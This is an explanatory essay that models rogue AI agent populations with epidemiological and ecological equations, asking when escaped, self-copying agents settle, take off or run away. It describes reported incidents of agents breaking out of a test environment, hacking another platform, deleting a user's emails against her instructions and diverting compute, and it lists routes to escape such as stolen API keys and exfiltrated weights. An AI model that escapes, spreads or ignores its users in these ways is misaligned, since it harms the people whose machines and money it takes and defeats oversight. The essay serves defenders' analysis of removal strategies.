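# Rogue AI populations: stable nuisance or runaway growth?

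## What would it mean for rogue AI agents to become endemic, or to run away?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by repeatedly planning, acting through software tools and observing the outcome. A rogue AI agent is one that keeps acting, on computing power it has obtained, without the authorisation of any person or organisation able to stop it. If such agents can also buy or steal access to more machines and start more agents there, they form a population whose size depends on how fast it gains and loses members. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, call this problem "ecological safety", to distinguish it from the safety of a single agent or a group of constant size.

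Rogue AI agents might become another chronic nuisance like crime, spam or endemic disease, always present and costly but bounded. Or the agents' own gains might keep raising the level at which their numbers could settle, so that growth stops only at physical limits or when people remove the agents.

### Who belongs to the population

Whether an AI agent counts as rogue depends on whether someone has authorised it and can stop it. A criminal who runs a hundred hacking agents and can shut them down at will has authorised them, so they are criminal tools rather than rogue agents. If the police arrest him and the agents keep renting servers with stolen money, the agents have become rogue.

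The press uses the term "rogue AI" more loosely. David Krueger, founder of the organisation Evitable, argued in Fortune (March 2026) that rogue AI was "no longer hypothetical", citing three incidents in three weeks. One agent published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted its user's emails while she told it to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The first two incidents did not change the number of agents. The third is more relevant because a population of agents needs money and machines, but mining does not add agents by itself.

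Crawley and Tanaka count a system as a member of the population only when it is running and can contribute to later attempts to add more. Copying a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model), seizing a machine, or restarting a program counts only if it results in an additional working agent, so a thousand stolen copies sitting on a disk add nothing to the population. A controller and its internal helpers count as one member when they act as one system, even if there are fifty helpers. New members need not be copies of old ones, because the agents might start a different model or recruit an AI system that is already running.

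These rules exclude most of what newspapers call rogue AI. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to a system, by technical means or by trickery, and breaking out means leaving an environment meant to contain the agent. Both have happened, for instance in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October 2026, though he thought they might be near.

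Rogue agents can establish a lasting population only through full escape, in which an agent runs on machines outside its developer's control and the developer can no longer shut it down. An agent that breaks into a remote server may do a great deal of damage there, but it still runs where its operator started it and stops when the operator ends the run. An agent that has infiltrated an organisation depends on that organisation's machines and accounts, and loses access to them when it is discovered.

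The word "lasting" matters in that claim. Crawley and Tanaka treat the recruitment of already running agents in the Hugging Face incident as a way of adding members, so by their count a population can grow for a time inside one company's systems. It lasts until the company notices and pulls the plug. The other types of activity can also lead to full escape. Crawley and Tanaka list three routes to additional agents:

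- Agents steal API keys, the credentials that bill the use of a model to somebody's account, and run more agents on them. The company that serves the model can still cut these off.
- Agents break into other people's computers and start an open-weight model there, meaning one that anyone may download. No single company can then switch the new agents off, even if the original agent never left its developer's machines.
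- Agents copy their own weights to outside servers and launch them there.

An escape adds an agent to the population, but as Crawley and Tanaka point out, this does not by itself make the population self-sustaining, because agents have to be added faster than they are lost.

### Four courses a population can take

A few quantities are enough to describe what may happen after an escape.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
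|---|---|---|
| N | Population | The number of rogue agents running at a given time and able to help add more |
| b | Addition rate | New agents added per existing agent per unit of time while usable machines are plentiful |
| m | Removal rate | The share of existing agents lost per unit of time through shutdown, detection, expired access or lack of funds |
| R0 | Reproduction number | New agents that one agent adds over its lifetime while machines are plentiful; b/m in the simple model |
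| K | Ceiling | The largest population that the available machines, money and access could support if nothing were removed |
| A | Capability | How good rogue agents are at gaining and keeping resources, relative to the defences they face |
| L | Loop strength | The exponent saying how strongly present capability, acting through a larger population, feeds further capability gains |

Suppose, for illustration, that each agent adds 0.2 agents a week and that a quarter of agents disappear every week. An agent then lasts four weeks on average and produces an average of 0.8 new agents, so R0 is 0.8. Each generation is smaller than the one before, and the population goes extinct. New escapes may keep a few rogue agents around, but these will die out once the escapes stop.

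If losses instead fall to a tenth of the agents each week, an agent lasts ten weeks on average and adds two successors, so R0 is 2 and numbers rise. This growth may not last long, because as agents occupy the machines that are easy to get, each further agent becomes harder to add. Additions per agent then fall until they match losses. Ecologists and epidemiologists call the result an endemic equilibrium, a level above zero at which additions equal removals and to which the population returns after a small disturbance. For example, if the authorities shut down a tenth of the agents in one raid, machines become a little easier for the survivors to get, and the population recovers.

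That equilibrium may be low, which is the second course, or high, which is the third. The mechanism is the same in both, but the level depends on how many machines the agents could use at all (K) and how far R0 exceeds one. A few hundred agents running on neglected servers would be a low equilibrium, and tens of millions spread through the world's commercial data centres would be a high one.

The fourth course is runaway growth, in which the population has no stable level short of physical limits because its own gains keep increasing the size it can sustain. For example, agents might use the resources they hold to get better at defeating defences, which would let them take over machines they couldn't before. The additional machines would support more agents, whose work would improve their capabilities further.

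The starting number of agents may also determine which course a population takes. If agents succeed mainly by working together, there may be a takeoff threshold, a size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. Ecologists call the cause a strong Allee effect. Twenty escaped agents might then die out even if two thousand agents running the same model would spread.

A population's current growth rate is a poor guide to whether it will level off or run away. Suppose a population starts with one agent and doubles every day under a fixed ceiling of 10,000. It would nearly reach that ceiling in two and a half weeks, which would look terrifying to anyone watching, and then level off. A runaway population can grow much more slowly at first. If a population is already at a ceiling of 10,000 and its gains raise that ceiling by 5% a month, hardly anyone would notice a change for the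 first few months, but after ten years at that pace the ceiling would be about 3.5 million and still rising.

Crawley and Tanaka's model of "takeoff" describes early growth. It assumes that computing power, credentials and recruitable systems do not become scarce, and they say the growth it predicts holds only while that remains true. A population that takes off in their sense could still end at a stable level, high or low.

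A ceiling can also rise for reasons unrelated to the agents. The world builds more computers every year, and an endemic population would probably grow with them, as a parasite population grows with its host's. That growth would be unwelcome, but it lacks the feedback that defines a runaway.

### Stable does not mean harmless, or self-maintaining

A stable population of rogue agents can still do serious harm, because harm depends on what each agent does as well as on how many there are. A population of ten thousand might hold steady for years whether its agents send fraudulent invoices or can shut down hospitals. Harm can also grow while the number of agents stays flat, if the agents become more capable and defences improve just fast enough to hold the number down. A society can come to treat a lot of damage as normal. Sourbut puts the present cost of cyberattacks at trillions of dollars a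 year and calls it "largely manageable".

It also matters why a population stays at a given level. Some agents run out of funds or lose access when a credential expires, while defenders find and shut down others. Suppose, as before, that each agent adds 0.2 successors a week, and that 10% of agents fail each week on their own while investigators remove another 15%. Total losses are 25%, R0 is 0.8, and the population shrinks. An observer might conclude that rogue agents are a self-limiting problem and recommend cutting the investigators' budget. Without the investigators, losses would drop to 10%, R0 would return to 2, and any remaining agents would multiply. Low numbers are therefore weak evidence about what would happen without investigators, unless somebody also measures how many agents they remove.

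Defenders can respond in two ways. Absorption, such as keeping backups and setting spending limits on accounts, limits the harm from attacks without reducing the number of attackers. Active removal means finding and shutting down rogue agents or cutting off their money and machines. Patching vulnerable software does some of both, since it protects the victim and lowers b by denying agents a place to run.

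If the population would settle at a low level by itself, absorbing the harm is probably enough, and whether to hunt agents down depends on whether the harm prevented justifies the effort. If it would settle at a high level, removal may well be worth the effort, but a single purge helps only temporarily because the population grows back. If the population takes off only above a certain size, a single purge can end the problem, provided it pushes numbers below that threshold. Under runaway growth, absorbing the harm eventually fails if it is the only response, and delay makes the population harder to contain because defenders later face more agents, and better ones. Hunting a population that would have stayed small wastes effort, but tolerating one that runs away is the worse mistake because it may be impossible to reverse.

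Rogue agents would be hard to remove because no single authority could act on all of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, contrasts agents that all belong to one organisation, which can act on every one of them, with agents in open environments that have no central governing authority. Escaped agents would be in open environments, where hosting companies, payment firms and police forces in many countries would each hold part of the power to remove them.

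### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Many commentators reject the word "rogue" for anything seen so far. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody treats it as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines, but takes the incidents themselves seriously. An expert quoted in Fortune (August 2026) said the agents in an Anthropic case were doing "exactly what human beings told them to do". Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argued in an interview published by the AI Now Institute, where she works, that OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that could have prevented the Hugging Face incident entirely. She said that talk of autonomy or intent lets the company escape responsibility and makes its products look unstoppable.

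In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Archer and Suhendra (2026) go further and argue that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself. A rogue AI is supposed to be generally intelligent, yet unable to see when obeying a command literally has become absurd. They argue that a truly general intelligence would step back and question the command. In their view, language models cannot do this because they are "plot extenders", which continue a course set by earlier text. They conclude that the incidents show the limits of AI's generality.

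Part of this dispute is about definitions. Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* starts from an entity that sets and pursues its own goals, and a critic can fairly ask for evidence that any present system does so. But Bengio's definition allows those goals to be subgoals of ones that humans provided. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), avoids the problem by describing the summer's incidents in terms of the boundaries that the models crossed without anyone's specific authorisation. The definition of a rogue agent given above takes the same approach as IST's paper.

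Häggström, in *Going rogue*, replies to Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity who had warned against crediting OpenAI's models with an agenda of their own. Häggström accepts nearly all of Buckley's facts, including that the models were still trying to maximise their score on the test they had been given. But the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that ruins the world by pursuing a harmless-sounding production target without limit, is also pursuing the goal it was given. If "didn't go rogue" covers that case as well, the phrase is not reassuring. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, describes the same pattern at a small scale. A researcher tried to train a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backward because it had no sensors at the rear. We can predict more collisions from this behaviour without assuming that the machine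 is malicious.

Häggström's side has the stronger case on population growth, because neither b nor m is defined in terms of intention. An agent that rents a server and starts a second agent raises N by one, whether it wanted to survive or was completing a badly specified task. Similarly, when Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a human had produced them.

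Archer and Suhendra's argument still matters for the quantities, though it is unclear in which direction. If language models cannot reconsider a failing plan, rogue agents may adapt poorly when defenders change tactics, which would keep A low. The same inability would also let an agent keep acquiring machines long after its original task had become pointless. Khlaaf's criticism applies earlier, to the escapes that could start a population. Competent containment makes escapes rarer, and if it prevented all of them, there would be no population to model. But once agents are running on machines that their developer does not control, better engineering by the developer no longer removes them.

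## When does a population of copying agents settle at a stable level?

Three of the quantities defined above, the addition rate b, the removal rate m and the ceiling K, are enough to build the simplest model in which a rogue population can level off:

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K) − mN

The left side is the rate at which the number of agents, N, changes. The term bN is the number of agents the population would add each day if usable machines were plentiful, so with b = 0.30, 100 agents would add 30 a day. The factor 1 − N/K is the share of usable machines that are still free, assuming one agent per machine. When agents hold half of the machines, half of their attempts reach a machine that is already taken, so each agent adds half as many new ones. The last term, mN, is the number of agents that disappear each day from any cause.

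Crawley and Tanaka break the addition rate, b, into three parts that are measurable in principle: the chance that an attempt to add agents succeeds, the number of agents that a success adds, and the time an attempt takes. If an attempt takes five days, half of all attempts succeed and each success adds three agents, b is 0.5 × 3 ÷ 5, or 0.30 a day. The factor 1 − N/K makes a stable level possible, but their model leaves it out.

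While N is much smaller than K, that factor is close to one, so the population changes by about (b − m)N a day and grows if b exceeds m. An agent lasts 1/m days on average and adds b others a day, so it adds an average of b/m over its lifetime. This number is R0, and it exceeds one exactly when b exceeds m.

Growth stops once additions per agent have fallen as far as losses per agent, which happens when b(1 − N/K) = m. Solving for N gives the stable level, written N*:

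N* = K(1 − m/b) = K(1 − 1/R0)

The population returns to N* after a disturbance because when it is below N*, each agent adds more than m successors a day, and when it is above N*, each adds fewer than m. A small gap closes at the rate b − m, which is also the early growth rate, so populations that spread faster at first also recover faster.

### A million machines

Suppose rogue agents could use 1,000,000 machines, b is 0.30 a day and m is 0.10 a day. R0 is then 3, and the stable level is about 667,000 agents. Starting from one agent, the population at first grows by 20% a day, doubling about every 3.5 days. It reaches half the stable level after about 67 days and is within 1% of it after three months.

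If a single raid shut down half of the agents, the population would recover to 95% of its former level in about two weeks. Even if the raid shut down 99% of them, the same recovery would take less than six weeks. A lasting reduction requires a change in b, m or K. The table shows what happens if only m changes.

| Removal rate m (per day) | R0 | Early doubling time | Stable level N* | Agents lost per day at that level |
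|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 2.8 days | 833,000 | 42,000 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 3.5 days | 667,000 | 67,000 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 4.6 days | 500,000 | 75,000 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 6.9 days | 333,000 | 67,000 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 14 days | 167,000 | 42,000 |
| 0.29 | 1.03 | 69 days | 33,000 | 10,000 |
| above 0.30 | below 1 | none | 0 | 0 |

Each extra percentage point of daily removal lowers the stable level by about 33,000 agents. Raising m from 0.10 to 0.25 lowers it to about 167,000, and once m exceeds 0.30 the population dies out. As the last column shows, a loss of 67,000 agents a day is consistent with a population of either 667,000 or 333,000, so official counts of shutdowns are poor evidence of whether defenders are reducing the population.

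The population therefore normally settles at a stable level above zero whenever R0 exceeds one and b, m and K stay fixed, even without wise policy or restraint by the agents. But that level need not be low. For fewer than 1% of the machines to be occupied, R0 has to lie between 1 and about 1.01, which in this example means a removal rate between 29.7% and 30% a day. Two unrelated rates are unlikely to match that closely. So there must be a further reason to expect rogue agents to be a small permanent nuisance, either that K is small or that something keeps R0 close to one.

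The early growth rate isn't enough to predict the level at which the population settles, because growth depends on the difference between b and m, while the level depends on their ratio. A population initially grows 20% a day if b = 0.30 and m = 0.10, or if b = 1.20 and m = 1.00. It levels off at 667,000 in the first case but at 167,000 in the second, where R0 is only 1.2.

### The same equation in epidemiology and ecology

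Epidemiologists call this the SIS model, for "susceptible, infected, susceptible", because a host that recovers can catch the disease again. Hethcote (1989), in *Three Basic Epidemiological Models*, recommends it for bacterial diseases such as gonorrhoea and meningitis. Here the hosts are usable machines, and a machine can be occupied again after its owner cleans it. In Hethcote's exact solution, the share of infected hosts approaches 1 − 1/R0 from any starting value above zero if R0 exceeds one, and otherwise falls to zero. The population therefore returns to N* after large disturbances as well as small ones.

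Ecologists know the equation as logistic growth. LibreTexts, an open textbook library, shows the rearrangement for the SIS model, and in the symbols used here it reads

dN/dt = (b − m)N(1 − N/N*)

*Approximations of the Quasi-Stationary Distribution of a Logistic SIS Model* (Nåsell, 2022) accordingly treats the SIS model as a special case of the logistic model that Verhulst published in 1838. In the rearranged form, the million-machine population has a carrying capacity of 667,000, which could be mistaken for the number of machines available to the agents. A third of the machines were still free when the population stopped growing, but they were too hard to find for new copies to outpace the loss of existing agents.

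The choice of SIS matters because a disease that leaves its survivors immune behaves differently. In Hethcote's model of a short outbreak of such a disease, infections peak and then fall to zero as susceptible hosts run out. The disease can become endemic only if births keep supplying new hosts. A software patch that permanently protected a machine would push a rogue population toward that pattern. But a patch closes only one weakness, and agents may find another or use a stolen password instead. New machines also keep arriving. SIS therefore seems the better starting point, though it is probably pessimistic for well-maintained machines.

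Researchers already apply the model to AI agents. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes malicious instructions that spread from agent to agent, and projects their spread through 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle. The resulting R0 is 21 to 32, which by the formula above would leave 95% to 97% of the agents infected. These figures assume that operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. If they cleaned up 25%, R0 would drop to roughly 4 to 6. The projection covers the takeover of agents that are already running, so its K is the number of such agents, and its R0 doesn't directly apply to agents that start new copies on seized machines.

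In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured one factor in that kind of spread. They gave agents an unsafe task already in progress and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups, agents took prohibited actions in 40% to 95% of these runs, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. This is evidence that agents can be easy to recruit even if they rarely misbehave by themselves. Estimating R0 would also require knowing how many others each recruit reaches and how soon it stops.

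An AI system's R0 depends on its environment as well as its weights. The same system could have an R0 of 3 among neglected servers and 0.8 among well-guarded ones. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) explains that a pathogen's R0 is likewise not a biological constant, and that R0 does not measure speed or severity. An R0 of 3 could therefore describe agents that triple their number in a week or in a year.

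### Why small founding groups often die out

The equation treats N as a continuous quantity, which is reasonable for 600,000 agents but misleading for three. An R0 of 3 is only an average, so a single escaped agent may still disappear before it adds another.

The standard way to include luck is the birth-and-death process, in which each agent independently adds another at rate b and disappears at rate m. Kendall (1948), in *On the Generalized "Birth-and-Death" Process*, gave the general solution, including the probability of eventual extinction. The simple case takes a few lines. Let q be the chance that the line founded by one agent dies out. The founder's first event is its own removal with probability m/(b + m), and the line then ends. Otherwise the founder adds an agent, and the line dies out only if both of the resulting lines do, which has probability q². So

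q = m/(b + m) + [b/(b + m)] × q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = m/b. When b exceeds m, the probability that one founder's line dies out is the smaller solution, m/b. With b = 0.30 and m = 0.10, that probability is one third, but if the line survived, its agents would occupy two thirds of a million machines.

A population with several founders dies out only if every founder's line does. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020) gives the chance of a major outbreak from n initial cases as 1 − (1/R0)^n. Researchers used this formula during the West African Ebola epidemic to judge the risk to Nigeria. At an R0 of 3, the lines of five founders all die out only 0.4% of the time. At an R0 of 1.2, a single founder's line dies out 83% of the time, and the lines of ten founders all die out 16% of the time.

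The arithmetic is the same whether ten agents escape together or one at a time over several years, as long as conditions don't change. Chance extinction is therefore decent protection against one accident but poor protection against a steady trickle of them. Because an escape can die out by chance, one that does is only weak evidence that R0 is below one. The formula assumes that the founders' fates are independent. That may often be false, in a way that makes it likelier that they all die out. Ten agents running on one stolen account all vanish when the company cancels the account, so they count for little more than one founder.

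Differences between agents make early extinction even more likely. In the simple process at an R0 of 3, a quarter of agents disappear before adding any others. If instead nine agents in ten never add any and the tenth adds thirty on average, R0 is still 3, but a single founder's line dies out 93% of the time. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated harmful instructions spreading among AI agents and found a similar imbalance. Among agents infected early enough to have time to pass the instructions on, 43% infected no other agent, while the most infectious 20% caused 62% of the later infections. We don't know whether agents would create new copies as unevenly, but it's plausible, since an agent that lands on a well-funded account can do far more than one on an old laptop.

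Luck matters much less once a population is established. At the stable level of 667,000, random variation would typically move the number of agents up or down by only about 600. Every such population eventually dies out, because zero is the only level from which it can't recover. But as *Stochastic Time to Extinction of an SIQS Epidemic Model with Quiescence* (2025) notes, the expected time to extinction rises steeply once R0 passes one in a large population. With a million machines and an R0 of 3, the wait would be too long to rely on the population dying out by chance.

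Below the threshold, even very large outbreaks die out fairly soon. According to *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* (2013), the time to extinction grows only with the logarithm of the number of hosts. Defenders may still have to keep paying for removals for months. If they raised m to 0.35 in the million-machine example, the 667,000 agents would take about eight months to fall to one, and if the effort lapsed in the seventh month, the survivors would start to multiply again.

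### Where the assumptions could fail

The calculations above leave out new arrivals from outside. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, considers coding agents that are allowed to copy themselves, a small fraction of whose copies start spawning outside the permitted environment. Monitoring removes these strays fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every stray line dies out. Yet the expected number of strays can grow without limit if the authorised population keeps expanding. If strays arrive at a constant rate, their number instead settles at that rate divided by m − b. In the shrinking population described earlier, each agent adds 0.2 others a week and a quarter of agents disappear each week. One new escape a week would maintain about 20 rogue agents, and fifty a week would maintain about 1,000. The population would hold steady, or grow if escapes became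 more frequent, even though R0 stayed at 0.8. Stopping the escapes would let this population die out, but would do little about an established population with an R0 above one.

A fixed K, the number of usable machines, is perhaps the least realistic assumption over periods of years. The stable level is proportional to K, so if K doubles and nothing else changes, the population eventually doubles too. The conclusion that the population settles at a stable level fails more seriously if the agents raise K by becoming more capable.

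The addition rate won't stay fixed either, since it should jump when a new software weakness becomes known and drop as owners patch it. Regular ups and downs don't seriously weaken the model. Hethcote shows that if infectiousness varies with the seasons, the disease still dies out when the average R0 is at or below one, and otherwise settles into a repeating cycle instead of a constant level. Gonorrhoea cases in the United States followed such a seasonal pattern for decades. A lasting trend in b, or an addition rate that rises with the number of agents, could be a more serious problem for the model.

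Even mixing means that every agent is equally likely to reach every machine. This was far from true of old computer viruses. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) analysed virus incidents in a large, stable sample of PCs and found that viruses spread more slowly than exponential growth would predict, which models of local software exchange could explain. People mostly swapped programs with the same few contacts, so a virus soon reached machines that already had it. AI agents can try any machine reachable over the internet, which is closer to even mixing, but access still clusters by cloud provider, type of software and set of credentials. Clustering slows the spread and can hold a population well below N*. Near the threshold, a few very well-connected systems can have the opposite effect and sustain a population that would die out under even mixing.

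Finally, the model holds m constant however many agents there are. A growing population may attract more attention from defenders, and Crawley and Tanaka suggest extending their own model to include this. Nåsell gives the general logistic form, in which the loss rate per agent rises linearly with the number of agents. If m rose this way from 0.10 when rogue agents were rare to 0.30 when they held a tenth of the million machines, the population would level off at about 87,000 instead of 667,000. This is one way the population could settle at a low level without R0 happening to be just above 1. R0, which describes conditions when agents are rare, would still be 3, so the population would rebound whenever defenders lost interest.

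The share of agents removed each day can also fall as the population grows, if investigators have limited capacity. Suppose that 10% of agents fail each day on their own and that investigators can shut down at most 2,000 more. With b at 0.30 and a million machines, investigators can eliminate any population smaller than about 10,000. Above that size, the agents multiply faster than investigators can remove them, and the population climbs to about 657,000, only slightly below the level it would reach with no investigators.

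## Can cooperation among agents create a size above which the population takes off?

In the logistic model, agents spread most easily when they are few, because most machines are still free. But animals that depend on one another often do worst when they are few. African wild dogs struggle to catch prey in small packs, and the ecologists Allee and Bowen found in 1932 that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists call this benefit of numbers the Allee effect. It is weak if a small population still grows, only more slowly, and strong if the population must exceed a threshold size to grow.

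Crawley and Tanaka argue that rogue agents could show the strong kind if they cooperate to gain resources. Their model is deliberately simple and is meant to clarify the problem rather than predict real numbers.

### Agents that work alone

Suppose first that each agent tries to add others by itself. The three parts of the addition rate then have the symbols q (chance of success), κ (agents added per success) and τ (time per attempt), and μ is the share of agents lost during one attempt. So N agents add κqN and lose μN per period:

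τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

In the symbols used so far, b = κq/τ and m = μ/τ. The population grows if q exceeds μ/κ, which is the same as R0 exceeding one. In the earlier example, an attempt took five days and a success added three agents. With a removal rate of 0.10 a day, μ is 0.5, so the population grows if more than about 17% of attempts succeed. Gains and losses are both proportional to N, so apart from chance, a thousand agents are no more likely to take off than ten.

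### Agents that share an attempt

Now suppose that all N agents work on a single attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N). If it succeeds, each agent can add κ more, so the group gains κN. The equation is the same except that p(N) replaces q, so the chance of success can now depend on the size of the group.

Crawley and Tanaka derive p(N) by treating the attempt to add an agent as a search. The attempt takes a chain of steps, from finding an opportunity to checking that the new agent works, and most possible paths are dead ends. If each step offers B ways to continue, the work of exploring every path to depth d grows roughly as B^d, so the depth a group can reach grows only with the logarithm of the work it does.

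They then assume that each small increase in depth resolves the same fraction of the cases that still fail, at a rate ρ. The chance of failure falls exponentially with depth, which makes it a power of the work done. Finally, they assume that agents divide the paths between them and pool what they find, so that N agents do N times the work of one. The result is

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β), with β = ρ/ln B

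Here N_ref is a tested group size and p_ref is its success rate. Crawley and Tanaka call β the collaboration gain. Doubling the group multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). The model relies heavily on the assumption about depth, which they acknowledge doesn't follow from the existence of a search tree.

The critical size is where p(N) equals μ/κ:

N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

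No such size exists if μ is at least as large as κ, because then even certain success would not replace the losses.

In their example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents. Joint attempts by 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, μ/κ is 0.20 and β is 0.035, so N_crit is 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463. The laboratory would see half as many additions as losses in its largest group, and smaller groups would do worse. A population of 500 copies of the same model, with the same tools and facing the same defences, would on average grow, even though the laboratory might reasonably conclude from its tests that the model can't sustain a population.

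Cooperation helps very little in this example. With β at 0.035, doubling the group removes only 2.4% of failures, and halving the failure rate would take a group 400 million times larger. The threshold is as low as a few hundred agents only because the tested group's failure rate has to fall just from 90% to 80%. The threshold is therefore very sensitive to the tested group's success rate. By the same formula, it would be about 2,200 if the 16 agents succeeded 5% of the time, and about 90 if they succeeded 15% of the time. A more capable model could lower it sharply.

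Luck also matters more here than it did for independent agents, because a shared attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. The example fixes only the ratio of μ to κ, so we assume κ = 1 and μ = 0.2. A success then multiplies the group by 1.8, and a failure removes a fifth of its members. At 1,000 agents the average population grows by about 2% per attempt, but that growth comes from a few lucky runs, and the typical population shrinks. In a calculation that goes beyond Crawley and Tanaka's, the typical population starts to grow only at about 8,000 agents. The agents could reduce the effect of luck by running many smaller attempts in parallel, but each attempt would then have fewer agents.

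### Takeoff with a limited number of machines

The equation has no K in it, because it assumes that machines and credentials stay plentiful. If they become scarce, Crawley and Tanaka say, κ should depend on N. The simplest way to do this is to replace κ with κ(1 − N/K), as in the logistic model, and to keep the earlier K of 1,000,000 machines:

τ dN/dt = N[κ(1 − N/K)p(N) − μ]

The figures below are an original calculation from this extended equation, not Crawley and Tanaka's.

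| Rogue agents (N) | Chance that a joint attempt succeeds | Agents added per agent lost |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.8 |
| 463 | 20% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 34% | 1.5 |
| 462,000 | 37% | 1.0 |
| 700,000 | 38% | 0.6 |

The threshold stays near 463 agents, because that many agents use less than 0.05% of the machines. But growth now stops near 462,000 agents, so what Crawley and Tanaka call takeoff can lead to a high endemic equilibrium rather than runaway growth.

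Takeoff doesn't have to be fast either. With κ = 1 and μ = 0.2 again, the average population needs about 87 attempt periods to grow from 1,000 to 256,000. That is 20 months if an attempt takes a week, or under four days if it takes an hour.

This population needs a larger start to grow than one in the logistic model, and it is easier to eliminate. Removing 99.9% of the 462,000 agents would bring the population close to the threshold, and after a slightly larger purge the remaining agents would dwindle on their own. A lasting rise in removal is also more effective than in the logistic model. If m rose by a quarter, the stable level would drop to about 311,000 and the threshold would rise to about 3,000. If m rose by a little more than half, no population would grow, whatever its size.

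### What a success yields, and who notices

The takeoff threshold depends on the assumption that a success adds κN agents. This holds for an opening that every member can use once the group has found it, but not for a stolen account with room for 50 agents, which adds 50 whether ten agents or a thousand worked to get it. If each success adds a fixed number of agents, small teams have the advantage and the threshold disappears. In that case, with the success rates in the example, a group that made one joint attempt at a time and lost a fifth of its members per attempt would settle at about 30 agents.

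A constant loss rate per agent, as in the logistic model, fits expiring credentials better than detection, which might become more likely as the population grows. In the example, the chance of success rises by about 70% between 463 and 100,000 agents. If the loss rate per agent rose faster than that, the population would never take off. Cooperation might instead reduce losses, for example if agents restarted each other after a shutdown.

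Ecologists distinguish between two kinds of Allee effect. In a component Allee effect, one part of an animal's fitness, such as survival, improves as the population grows. In a demographic Allee effect, the overall per-capita growth rate improves too, and only this kind can create a threshold population size. Experiments on group size in AI agents have so far measured task performance, so they are at best evidence of a component effect.

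The agents also have to be in contact. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, the agents shared discoveries on a message board. If defenders split 1,000 agents into three equal groups that couldn't communicate, each group would have about 333 agents, below the threshold of 463, and would shrink on average.

### Evidence that larger groups succeed more often

The only public security-task data that Crawley and Tanaka could fit come from *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a family of models. OpenAI tested single agents and groups of four and 16 on SEC-Bench Pro, which measures how well agents produce working exploits of known software flaws, and on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. Four agents scored 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, compared with 71.2% for one, and 92.2% on BrowseComp, compared with 90.4% for one.

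Crawley and Tanaka fitted β separately for five levels of reasoning effort and got values between 0.025 and 0.069 on SEC-Bench Pro, and between 0.113 and 0.328 on BrowseComp. If everything else in their example stayed the same, the SEC-Bench Pro values would put the threshold between about 90 and about 1,800 agents, and the BrowseComp values between 23 and 45. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and OpenAI gave no trial counts or standard errors. Neither test involves setting up another agent. Crawley and Tanaka therefore treat the fits only as a check that the data don't contradict their formula.

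*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger groups of agents, which had six hours without internet access to rebuild complex programs from scratch. On the benchmark's five hardest tasks, the average share of tests passed rose from 19.3% with one agent to 28.8% with 128. On one of these tasks, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, the share rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024. The formula for p(N) would give a β of roughly 0.03 for the five tasks and 0.06 for pandoc, similar to the SEC-Bench Pro values. But these scores include credit for partial success, and a rogue agent gains little from a partly finished copy.

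Other experiments found that groups can do worse than individuals. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Groups did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis that agents could divide up, and up to 70.0% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. Extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent scored above about 45%. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested for this relationship with ability and did not detect it. In the one case where a single agent's ability index was below 45%, the group still scored 23 points lower.

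Setting up a new agent probably involves both parallel and sequential work. Agents can look for opportunities in parallel, but they can't start a model on a machine before they have access to it. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates tasks like this, in which a step can start only when its prerequisites are finished, so extra agents can help only if enough steps are ready.

Some of the negative findings apply less to a rogue population than to a company deciding how to spend its budget. Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents equal computing power, whereas each new rogue agent brings a machine with it. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to work in organisations with up to eight hired specialists. The largest organisations scored 39.0% on a test of mathematical proofs, against 23.8% for a single agent. Across the paper's benchmarks, a single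 agent allowed to produce as much text as an organisation recovered about four fifths of the organisations' average gain. A company might conclude that it needs more computing rather than more agents, but rogue agents would get both together. However, the organisations brought no benefit on coding, which seems closer to the skills that agents need to spread, and this counts against the threshold.

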